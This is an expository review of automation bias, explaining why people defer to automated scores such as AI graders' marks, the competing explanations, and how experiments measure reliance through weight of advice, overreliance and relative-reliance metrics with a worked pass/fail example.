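# Automation bias in high-stakes assessment: why people defer to automated scores and how that deference is measured

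## What automation bias is and the explanations offered for it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when better evidence, or one's own judgement, points the other way. Suppose a teacher is checking an AI's mark for a pupil's exercise. Four of the five answers are right, so the work deserves 8 out of 10, but the AI gave it 5. The teacher can see which answers are right and is free to change the mark, but leaves it at 5. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) put this case to teachers in Greece, who left the unfairly low mark unchanged more often when it was labelled as an AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's.

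Schools encountered automation bias later than airlines, power plants and hospitals. Those industries brought in automated aids decades ago, partly to reduce human error, and kept a person to catch the machine's errors. That arrangement works only if the person does catch them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. With an AI grader (any automated system that scores student work, from older essay-scoring engines to language models), the teacher does the checking, and a pupil's mark depends on it.

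### The cockpit research

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center on airline cockpits, introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. By then, flight computers had taken over much of the mental work of flying, including navigating, finding fuel-efficient routes and spotting faults. Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves a person from having to think something through. They and their colleagues kept this wording in a later study of pilots.

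Defining automation bias as a shortcut assumes an explanation for it. Under that definition, a pilot who studied every instrument and still followed a wrong instruction did not, strictly speaking, show automation bias. Kahn and colleagues define it by its outcome, over-reliance on a system even against contradictory information, and leave the cause open. This is safer because researchers disagree about the cause.

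Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of this research, distinguishes two types of error. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error happens when people act on wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. A teacher makes an omission error by overlooking a copied paragraph because the AI grader raised no alert, and a commission error by accepting the grader's incorrect score of 5.

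Errors of commission and omission have both caused serious accidents outside the classroom. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, opens with a fatal error of commission. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near the city. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, and the first was at Bogotá, far behind the plane. The crew selected it, the plane began to turn towards Bogotá, and shortly afterwards it hit a mountain. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an error of omission on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

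Complacency, a related idea, means poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that shows how it arises. Participants in a flight simulation did two tasks by hand while monitoring a third that was automated. The automation was right 87.5% of the time for some participants and 56.25% of the time for others, and for the rest it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People over-relied on the automation when its accuracy stayed constant, even at the lower level, but monitored it properly when its accuracy kept changing. Over-reliance also did not appear when the automated task was their only one.

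Researchers define automation bias and complacency differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, attribute errors from wrong advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency, whereas Mosier and Skitka put both under automation bias. It seems cleanest to use "complacency" for lax monitoring and "omission error" for a problem missed as a result. Human inattention alone does not explain the lax monitoring, since people with an imperfect aid in Skitka's simulator missed events that people with no aid mostly caught.

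### Two claims under one name

People use "automation bias" for two quite different claims:

- people lean on a machine more than its accuracy warrants;
- people lean on a machine more than they would lean on a person who gave the same advice.

To test whether people rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, a researcher has to know how accurate the machine is and how well people do without it, but does not need a human adviser for comparison. To test whether people favour machines over other people, the researcher has to compare how they respond to identical advice from a machine and a human adviser, and whether the advice is right matters much less.

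Over-reliance on a machine and a preference for machines over people can occur separately. A teacher who lets a wrong score of 5 from an AI stand, and would just as readily let a colleague's wrong 5 stand, over-relies on the AI but has no preference for machines. Anchoring alone could produce this behaviour, because people's judgements shift towards a number they have already seen, whatever its source. Another teacher might have two advisers, an AI and a colleague, who are each right 19 times out of 20, and follow the AI nine times in ten but the colleague only half the time. This teacher favours the AI but doesn't trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The mistake is following the colleague too rarely.

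Dzindolet and colleagues anticipated this confusion in a footnote. They reserved "automation bias" for the heuristic use of advice, and added that they would expect people to use human advice the same way. They used "bias toward automation" for the expectation that machines outperform people. Definitions still vary. Kahn and colleagues' definition doesn't mention a human adviser, while the psychology news site PsyPost, reporting on the Greek experiment in June 2026, described automation bias as cases where people "blindly trust automated outputs over human judgment", which is close to a claim about machines versus people.

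Only a preference for the machine over an equally informative person amounts to overtrust *relative to human judges*. A commission error, however spectacular, leaves it open what the same person would have done with the same bad advice from a colleague. (The Cali crew might have accepted a wrong beacon from an air traffic controller too. Nobody can know.)

In research comparing human and machine advisers, algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Because both terms are relative, someone can show algorithm aversion and still over-rely on a machine, giving its advice less weight than a colleague's but following it too often when it is wrong.

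### Trust and reliance

Lee and See reviewed decades of writing on trust and found it defined variously as an expectation, a willingness to act, and a state of vulnerability that results from acting. They resolved this disagreement with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance, which other writers call deference, is a behaviour, the extent to which the person's decision follows the advice.

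In this account, trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. For the same reason, Lee and See object to defining trust as behaviour. A researcher who infers trust directly from what people do will attribute to it some effects of tiredness or haste.

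Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability or, in terms of evidence, belief that a system is more accurate than anyone has shown it to be. Distrust falls short of the capability. Resolution and specificity also matter for grading. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability; a teacher who trusts an excellent AI grader and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a system, so a teacher might rely on the same AI grader for arithmetic but not for a history essay. A single question about whether someone trusts "the AI" cannot capture these distinctions.

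Behaviour has a parallel set of terms. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Much of the older literature uses "misuse" and "disuse", terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A teacher with forty scripts left at eleven at night may accept an AI grader's marks despite thinking it is poor. Another may think the grader is nearly perfect and still re-mark every script because the school requires it. Evidence of overreliance is therefore not enough to establish overtrust.

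### Saving effort, and where attention goes

Mosier and Skitka offered three reasons why people rely too heavily on machines. People save mental effort, they treat the computer as an authority, and they feel less responsible when they share a task. Later work added a "machine heuristic", and much of this deference may also just be sensible use of advice. These five explanations overlap, and several could apply to the same teacher at once, but they lead to different predictions.

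The explanation closest to the original definition is that adopting the machine's answer takes less effort than gathering the evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues note that this happens by degrees, from giving the machine's answer too much weight to adopting it immediately. They cite a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

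If people defer to automation to save effort, they should rely on it more when they have more tasks or are tired or bored, and less when mistakes have serious consequences. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that overreliance might even disappear in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems. This evidence is anecdotal, and the soldiers may have had other reasons. The effort explanation also implies that people should defer to a colleague about as much as to a machine, since a colleague's answer saves as much work.

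Evidence that people defer even when it saves them no effort would count against this explanation. Skitka separates two routes to a commission error. In short-circuited analysis, people never look for the contrary evidence. In the other route, they notice it and discount it. Saving effort explains the first route well but does little to explain the second. To distinguish the two, Skitka ran scenario studies in which the automated and non-automated information were equally prominent, so that nobody had to search for either. The Greek teachers' exercise was similar, because a list showed which of the five answers were right and the teachers only had to count to four.

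Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, moved the emphasis from effort to attention. They reviewed the research on complacency and on automation bias, which had mostly been studied separately, and proposed a single model. In rough outline, a person supervises an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. The manual tasks visibly need attention and the automated one seems not to, so the person's attention shifts towards the manual tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the person learns that it is safe to look away, a process called learned carelessness. If the system then fails to give an alert, the person makes an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, the person may make a commission error because they don't look at the contrary evidence, look without taking it in, or take it in and discount it.

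It can be reasonable to put attention where the work is. Over-reliance develops when this becomes a habit, and it has little to do with laziness. The account fits the 1993 simulation well, in which over-reliance appeared only when the system was steady and people had competing tasks. It also predicts very little deference in a person with a single task, plenty of time and the evidence in view. If the bias persisted under those conditions, it would have to come mostly from the third route, in which people see the evidence but give it too little weight. Explaining that requires looking at what people believe about the machine.

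### Believing that the machine knows better

Mosier and Skitka's authority hypothesis is that people follow an automated system because they believe it to be more reliable. Dzindolet and colleagues refined this, arguing that people compare their estimate of the machine's reliability with their estimate of their own and rely on the machine when they judge it more reliable. On this account, a person's estimate of the machine's reliability is not enough to predict whether they will rely on it.

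People can misjudge their own accuracy or the machine's. They tend to overestimate their own, which pushes them towards underreliance, but they also tend to expect machines to perform well. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues report, participants were about to view 200 photographs of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and say whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Half expected help from a computer program and half expected to see the previous participant's answers. Both groups were told that the help would be imperfect. Participants predicted that the program would make about 14 errors and that the person would make about 46.

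That gap is large, and it existed before participants had seen either adviser at work. It does not carry over directly to marking, though, where a teacher may be comparing an AI grader with an experienced colleague. The human adviser here was another student looking at photographs, and the comparison does not show what the same participants would have expected from a trained spotter.

High expectations of a program did not always lead people to rely on it, either. In related experiments, people answered first, then saw the program's answer, and then chose whether their own answers or the program's would decide a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. The comparison model can account for this if people overrate themselves or want to feel in control, but the machine's authority alone cannot explain it.

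The belief explanation predicts that people's reliance on a machine depends on how they rate it compared with themselves, so making it more accurate will not increase reliance until they rate it above themselves. Deference by people who do not rate the machine highly should count against this explanation. For example, participants in Skitka's simulator knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not, and they underestimated the aid's reliability, yet they often followed its wrong directives over the gauges.

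The machine heuristic is closely related to the authority hypothesis, but it is a belief about machines in general. People who hold it assume that a result must be objective and exact because a computer produced it. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, describe it as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems, rooted in a long-standing assumption that machines perform better. Using three studies with 1,129 participants in all, they built a seven-question scale to measure how strongly a person holds the belief. They also identified six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

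Some beliefs about machines are negative, such as that they are "rigid" or "superfluous." Someone who thinks machines are fair may follow an AI grader on a multiple-choice test but ignore it on a poem because they also think machines are rigid. The heuristic therefore predicts that the preference for machine judgment will be stronger for work that looks mechanical and weaker, or even reversed, for work that seems to call for human understanding.

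Showing people how often each source has been right should distinguish the two beliefs. If people see that an AI and a colleague have each been right on 80 of 100 scripts, a belief that the AI is more able should fade. If they still follow the AI more than the colleague, a general assumption about machines is a more likely explanation. The heuristic would look doubtful if changing the label from "colleague" to "AI" made no difference, or if people who score high on Yang and Sundar's scale deferred no more than people who score low. In the Greek experiment, however, teachers rated the AI source less favourably than the human one, including on ability, yet left the AI's harsh mark unchanged more often. A simple version of either belief explanation does not predict this mismatch between opinion and behaviour.

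### Passing on the responsibility

People often work less hard in a group than alone, an effect that social psychologists call social loafing. Mosier and Skitka suggested that a person paired with a machine might do the same. Dzindolet and colleagues explained this with the psychologist James Shepperd's theory of motivation, which says that how hard people try depends on whether their effort seems necessary, whether the group's success will bring a reward, and whether that reward is worth the effort. Someone who thinks the machine is better at the task feels unnecessary and tries less hard. Belief in the machine's ability can therefore lead to loafing, so the two explanations overlap.

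Anonymity is a common cause of loafing, since nobody in a group of nine can tell who slacked. Dzindolet and colleagues did not expect it to play a part when one person works with one computer, because it is usually clear who did what.

Another explanation is that people defer to shift responsibility, rather than to save effort. A teacher who changes the AI's mark is responsible for the new one, but can blame the AI for an unchanged mark if a parent complains. Such a teacher might read the whole script, know that the AI's 5 is wrong, and keep it to avoid blame. Unlike loafing, which should reduce checking, this motive should lead teachers to defer even after checking fully. Making people answerable for the final decision should weaken both motives, but it could strengthen the motive to avoid blame if the rules punish teachers for overriding the system.

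A study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues gives the responsibility explanation limited support. They tested for a causal effect by making some pilots accountable for their performance, and found no significant difference. When they looked again at the data afterwards, the pilots who *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking.

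The soldier-spotting experiments also hint that people may feel less need to do their own share when their partner is a machine. Some participants who preferred to rely on their own answers said they felt morally obliged to. Of those who had worked with a human adviser, 44% gave this sort of reason, compared with 17% of those who had worked with the program. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 33 written comments by people who had turned the help down.

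If people deferred just as much in an anonymous exercise, with no real pupil and nobody to complain, that would be evidence against the idea that they defer to protect themselves from blame. If people who had demonstrably checked everything deferred as much as people who had not, that would be evidence against loafing as an explanation.

### Weighing advice sensibly

It is reasonable to take advice from a source that is often right, but anyone who does will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Such a commission error is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know how much the person should have relied on the advice.

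A simple calculation gives a benchmark. Suppose a teacher's own estimate of a mark, *x*, and the advice, *a*, both scatter around the true mark without leaning high or low, and that their errors are independent. Write *s* for the typical size (the standard deviation) of the teacher's errors and *t* for that of the adviser's. The combination with the smallest expected squared error is

*x* + *w*(*a* − *x*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

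The weight *w* on the AI's mark should be higher when the teacher's own marking is less reliable. Suppose a teacher reads an essay as an 8 and the AI gives it a 5. If both typically miss by one point, *w* is ½ and the best estimate is 6.5, so the teacher is right to move a long way towards the AI's mark. If the AI typically misses by two points, *w* drops to ⅕ and the best estimate is 7.4. In the exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, the teacher's own error is close to zero and so is *w*, which means no sensible weighting would leave that mark at 5. The opening case is therefore a much better example of automation bias than a borderline essay would be.

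A similar calculation applies to checking. If the machine errs with probability *p*, the harm from an uncaught error is *L*, and the burden of a check that would catch it is *c*, then the check is worth making only when *pL* exceeds *c*. Skitka's aid gave correct directives 94% of the time. With *p* at 0.06, the harm from an error must be more than about 17 times the burden of a check to justify checking. That is surely true in a cockpit, but a teacher might reasonably decide it is not true of a classroom quiz. Relying on an aid can also improve results on average. In Skitka's simulator, people with the aid got more right overall than those without it, despite their errors when it failed.

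One explanation for deference to machines is that people are weighing advice sensibly. If so, they should rely on a machine most when they are least sure of themselves, rely more on a more accurate machine, and treat a machine and a person alike once they know the two are equally good. Evidence that reliance stays the same when the reasons for it change, such as the machine's accuracy, would refute this explanation. Evidence that people treat advice labelled "AI" differently from advice labelled "colleague" would not be enough, because someone who has never seen either adviser at work has to guess which is better, and that guess may be reasonable.

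Dzindolet and colleagues report a result of that kind from another version of the soldier-spotting task, in which participants saw the program's answer before giving their own. Different groups had a program that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Participants erred on 27% of the trials where the program was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. That difference proves little, since anyone who takes useful advice will do worse when the advice is bad. But the groups did not differ from one another, which is harder to justify, because a sensible user should rely much more on a program that is right 90% of the time than on one that is right 60% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues were cautious about this finding, because participants had learned the program's accuracy early on and might have adjusted if they had received feedback after every trial.

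## How experiments measure deference to a machine

A teacher who leaves an AI's wrong score of 5 unchanged may have believed it, may have skimmed past it, or might have made the same mistake without the AI. The teacher might also have accepted the same score from a colleague. The final mark is identical in every case, so researchers have to compare it with marks that teachers give under other conditions. The choice of comparison determines which of these explanations the experiment can tell apart.

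### Four designs

The most direct design gives some people an aid with errors planted in its advice and gives others no aid. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, some of them with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of sample. People without help misclassified 4% of those samples, while people who had the AI's help and no warning about its errors misclassified 35%. Since the samples were easy for the unaided group, the wrong advice must have caused most of the extra errors. But this design compares groups, so it can't show whether the advice changed any particular person's mind.

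Researchers use the judge-advisor system, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in 1995, to observe how people change their minds. A participant makes a judgement, receives advice and then judges again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that without the initial judgement, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with an AI was persuaded by it or already held that view. They add that the difference matters ethically, because it is worse for AI advice to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to leave a wrong one uncorrected.

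Asking for a first judgement may change the second, though, because people tend to stay close to their own first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives this as one explanation for why people make too little use of advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The gap gives people time to forget their first answers, but it also allows ordinary inconsistency to affect the results, since an expert who looks at the same image twice may give two different answers even without advice.

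Outside the laboratory, officials who use automated assessments typically see the system's verdict and then confirm or modify it, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. An experiment in which people judge once, with the advice in view, copies this arrangement and is probably the closest match to a teacher checking an AI grader's marks. It can measure how accurate people's decisions are and how often they match the advice, but not what each person would have decided alone.

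Agudo and colleagues compared judging before seeing an AI's assessment with judging after. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that contradicted the statements in one case out of three. In that case, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, against 36.8% of those who had. Once their own opinions were recorded, the people who judged first saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% among those who had started with the AI's assessment.

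Other studies have found more protection from making one's own assessment first. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on clinical imaging, found that it reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that it helps against wrong advice but can lead experts to neglect an AI that is more accurate than they are. An experiment in which people judge first may therefore understate how far teachers would defer to software that shows its score straight away.

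The fourth design is the label experiment, in which everyone sees the same advice but is told, at random, that it came from a person or from a machine. Only the label differs between the groups, so any difference in how they respond must come from their beliefs about the source.

### What each comparison reveals

An experiment might ask three groups of teachers to mark the same exercise, which deserves an 8. One group sees no mark beforehand, another sees a 5 from a colleague, and the third sees a 5 from an AI. If their average marks are 8, 7 and 6.5, seeing a colleague's 5 lowered the mark by one point, and seeing an AI's 5 lowered it by half a point more.

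An experiment can detect a preference for the machine only if it includes a group that receives human advice. Without the group that saw a colleague's mark, the AI would appear to lower marks by a point and a half, and the researcher might attribute the whole drop to misplaced faith in machines. Two thirds of it would have happened with a colleague's advice.

If the researcher had instead left out the group that saw no mark, the half-point difference between the labels would remain but the full point that both groups lost would disappear from view. That point is where anchoring would show up, so an experiment needs judgements made without advice to detect it. The Greek experiment has this limitation. Goulas and colleagues showed each teacher a 5 in one of four versions, which combined a human or AI label with a mark that was too harsh or too lenient. No teacher started without a mark. The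 experiment can show what the label did but not what the 5 itself did. (The first judgement in a before-and-after study does a similar job to a separate group without advice, subject to the problems described above.)

Even with such a group, a shift towards a number is not necessarily anchoring. Teachers might move towards a colleague's 5 because they think the colleague has noticed something. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and took this as evidence of anchoring. But the AI also improved the pathologists' overall performance, and people sensibly averaging two useful estimates would produce the same pattern. To isolate anchoring, a researcher would have to show people a number they know to be uninformative.

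### Weight of advice

For judgements on a scale, such as marks out of ten, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a teacher first gives an essay 8, sees an AI's 5 and settles on 7, the weight of advice is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third. A weight of 0 means that the teacher ignored the advice, and 1 means that the teacher adopted it completely. (The fraction is easy to get wrong. The appendix to a 2026 review of reliance measures prints it upside down.)

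*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high competence. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight for independent, well-intentioned advice, which fits the weighting formula in the previous section only when the adviser and the judge are equally accurate.

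Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024) point out that a mean weight of 0.3 could describe someone who moves 30% of the way towards the advice every time, or someone who ignores it 70% of the time and copies it the other 30%. An earlier study by Soll and Larrick found peaks in the distribution of weights at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people mix strategies.

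The formula has awkward cases too. It is undefined when the first judgement already equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. If the teacher responds to the AI's 5 by raising the mark from 8 to 9, the weight is −⅓. Researchers often reset such values to 0, and values above 1 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

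Because this measure uses absolute distances, it doesn't show the direction of the change. The teacher who moved from 8 to 9, away from the AI's score, would get 0.2, as if the teacher had moved one point toward it.

The weight of advice also does not measure whether the advice was right. A teacher who adopts the suggested mark scores 1 whether that mark is accurate or badly wrong.

### Measures for right and wrong answers

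When each answer is simply right or wrong, as with a pass/fail decision, researchers can count cases instead. The two simplest measures also ignore whether the advice was right:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice / all decisions
- switch fraction = first answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from it

Two others separate good advice from bad:

- overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice
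- underreliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Schemmer and colleagues object to counting in this way, because it treats people as following advice when they merely happened to agree with it. They leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the advice and propose two measures for the rest:

- relative AI reliance = first answers that were wrong and that the person corrected by following right advice / all first answers that were wrong where the advice was right
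- relative self-reliance = first answers that were right and that the person kept against wrong advice / all first answers that were right where the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of advice would score 1 on both.

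### A hundred scripts

Suppose a teacher marks 100 scripts pass or fail and is right on 80 of them. An AI grader is right on 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72 scripts (0.8 × 0.9 × 100). Only the AI is right on 18, only the teacher is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2, so they disagree on 26.

A teacher who always defers to the AI gets 90 of the 100 scripts right, and one who never defers gets 80. A teacher who could tell which was right whenever they disagreed would get 98, missing only the two scripts that the teacher and the AI both marked wrongly.

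The teacher who always defers has an agreement fraction of 100 out of 100 and a switch fraction of 26 out of 26. Overreliance is 10 out of 10, because the teacher follows the AI on all ten scripts that it gets wrong. Underreliance is 0 out of 90. Relative AI reliance is 18 out of 18 and relative self-reliance is 0 out of 8. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the weight of advice is 1 on each of the 26 disagreements and undefined on the other 74 scripts.

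The table adds three other teachers. One never defers, one follows the AI on 18 of the 26 disagreements but picks them at random, and one defers exactly when the AI is right. The figures for random deferral are averages over many random picks.

| | Never defers | Always defers | Defers on 18 at random | Defers only when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts right out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 87 | 98 |
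| Agreement fraction | 74% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| Overreliance | 20% | 100% | 75% | 20% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 0% | 31% | 100% |

The teacher who defers at random and the one with perfect judgement have the same agreement and switch fractions, but the first gets 87 scripts right and the second gets 98. Researchers who reported only how often people followed the machine could not distinguish the two teachers.

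The column for the teacher who never defers illustrates Schemmer and colleagues' objection. This teacher would have given the same marks with the AI switched off, but still scores 20% for overreliance, because the AI got ten scripts wrong and the teacher made the same mistake unaided on two of them.

The measured rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues count cases in which a wrong AI estimate overturned an expert's right answer, and report a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. The teacher who always defers loses eight right answers in this way, which is 8% of all the scripts, 31% of the disagreements and 100% of the cases in which it could have happened. Total deference can therefore produce a single-digit rate, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret it.

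### When deference is warranted

The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A teacher who cannot tell which 18 does best by following it every time, even though this means replacing eight correct marks with wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when nobody can detect the AI's errors, people should always follow it if it is better on average and never follow it if it is worse.

A teacher may be more reliable on some scripts than on others. If the teacher's errors are independent of the AI's and the answer is pass or fail, the teacher should overrule the AI on exactly those scripts where the teacher is more reliable than the AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. A teacher who is 80% reliable on a borderline essay should accept the AI's answer. If the same teacher is 99% reliable on a spelling test, the teacher should overrule the AI there, because the teacher would be right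 in about 92% of their disagreements.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a general standard. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is the switch fraction in the example. They then compare people with two imaginary rational users. The first must either always follow the AI or never follow it, and this user's score, 90 here, is the rational baseline. The second uses all the information available about each case, and this user's score is the rational benchmark. If the scripts gave no clue about who was right, the benchmark would also be 90 and the appropriate level of reliance would be 100%. If the scripts always showed who was right, the benchmark would be 98 and the appropriate level 69%. The appropriate level of reliance therefore depends on what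 the person could have worked out from the evidence.

This framework also splits people's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. If the scripts settle every disagreement, the teacher who always defers falls eight scripts short of the benchmark, all of it reliance loss. The teacher who defers on 18 disagreements at random has the appropriate level of reliance but still falls 11 scripts short. All of that is discrimination loss, so training this teacher to trust the AI more or less would not address it.

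Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than was optimal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people in experiments often cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice, and that explanations from the AI have rarely helped as much as researchers hoped.

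In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was higher with these explanations (38.87%) than without them (29.59%), but relative self-reliance did not differ significantly (69.45% with, 71.87% without).

The sum of the two measures is a rough test of whether people can tell right advice from wrong. If their willingness to switch has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, the sum is 100%, as it is for every teacher in the table except the perfect one. In the group without explanations, the sum was about 101%. Those participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues saw the high relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise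 wrong advice, but participants seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. With explanations, the sum was about 108%, a small improvement.

The share of wrong advice in an experiment also affects how participants' deference is judged. The AI in this experiment was normally right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants were right on about 55% of the reviews by themselves, so they could hardly have gained by deferring more unless they could spot the good advice. It therefore seems harsh to describe their low relative AI reliance as severe underreliance. Conversely, someone who reasonably expects an AI to be right 86% of the time, and follows it accordingly, will look gullible in an experiment where it is wrong half the time.

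Reporting results for right and wrong advice separately guards against some of these mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

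### What recent studies measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. They found three views of what the term means. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, in which people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and only the final decision counts. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which starts from the person's first answer. The other two took the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental.

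Two studies can report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour because the same event can fall into a different category in each of the three views. If a teacher wrongly fails a script, sees that the AI passed it and changes the mark to a pass, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view and correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view. In the dominance view it is beneficial over-reliance, even though "over-reliance" elsewhere means following wrong advice. If the teacher and the AI both wrongly fail the script and the mark stands, the case is over-reliance in the traditional view but is left out of the appropriateness view.

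Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance also differs from the one in the table. They count the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divide by all initial disagreements with the AI. The teacher who always defers scores 31% on their formula and 100% on the table's.

Twenty of the 22 studies used two-step designs, in which people judged before and after seeing the advice, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Twenty relied on novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that people doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake may not behave like real users. They also note that most of the measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice.

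A teacher checking an AI's marks is in nearly the opposite position. The teacher is trained, the AI's score is usually already on the screen, and an essay mark out of ten is a point on a scale with no agreed true value. Only one of the 22 studies reported the weight of advice, the measure best suited to marks on a scale. None of the tasks that the review lists involved marking pupils' work.

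## Experiments in which a decision aid gives wrong advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some people an automated aid for a simulated flight and gave others none. Both groups faced the same events, so the experiment could show whether an imperfect aid causes errors that people would not make alone. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a screen divided into four parts. In one part they used a joystick to keep their plane's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Another part showed a map, and they had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker. A third showed four gauges, with buttons to press when a reading went into the red. For half the students, the fourth part held an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response.

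The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of them and no alert for six. For the other six, it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid knew that it could fail in either way and that their other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce (41%), while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Any button press counted as a response, even a wrong one, so an omission error means that the student showed no sign of noticing the event.

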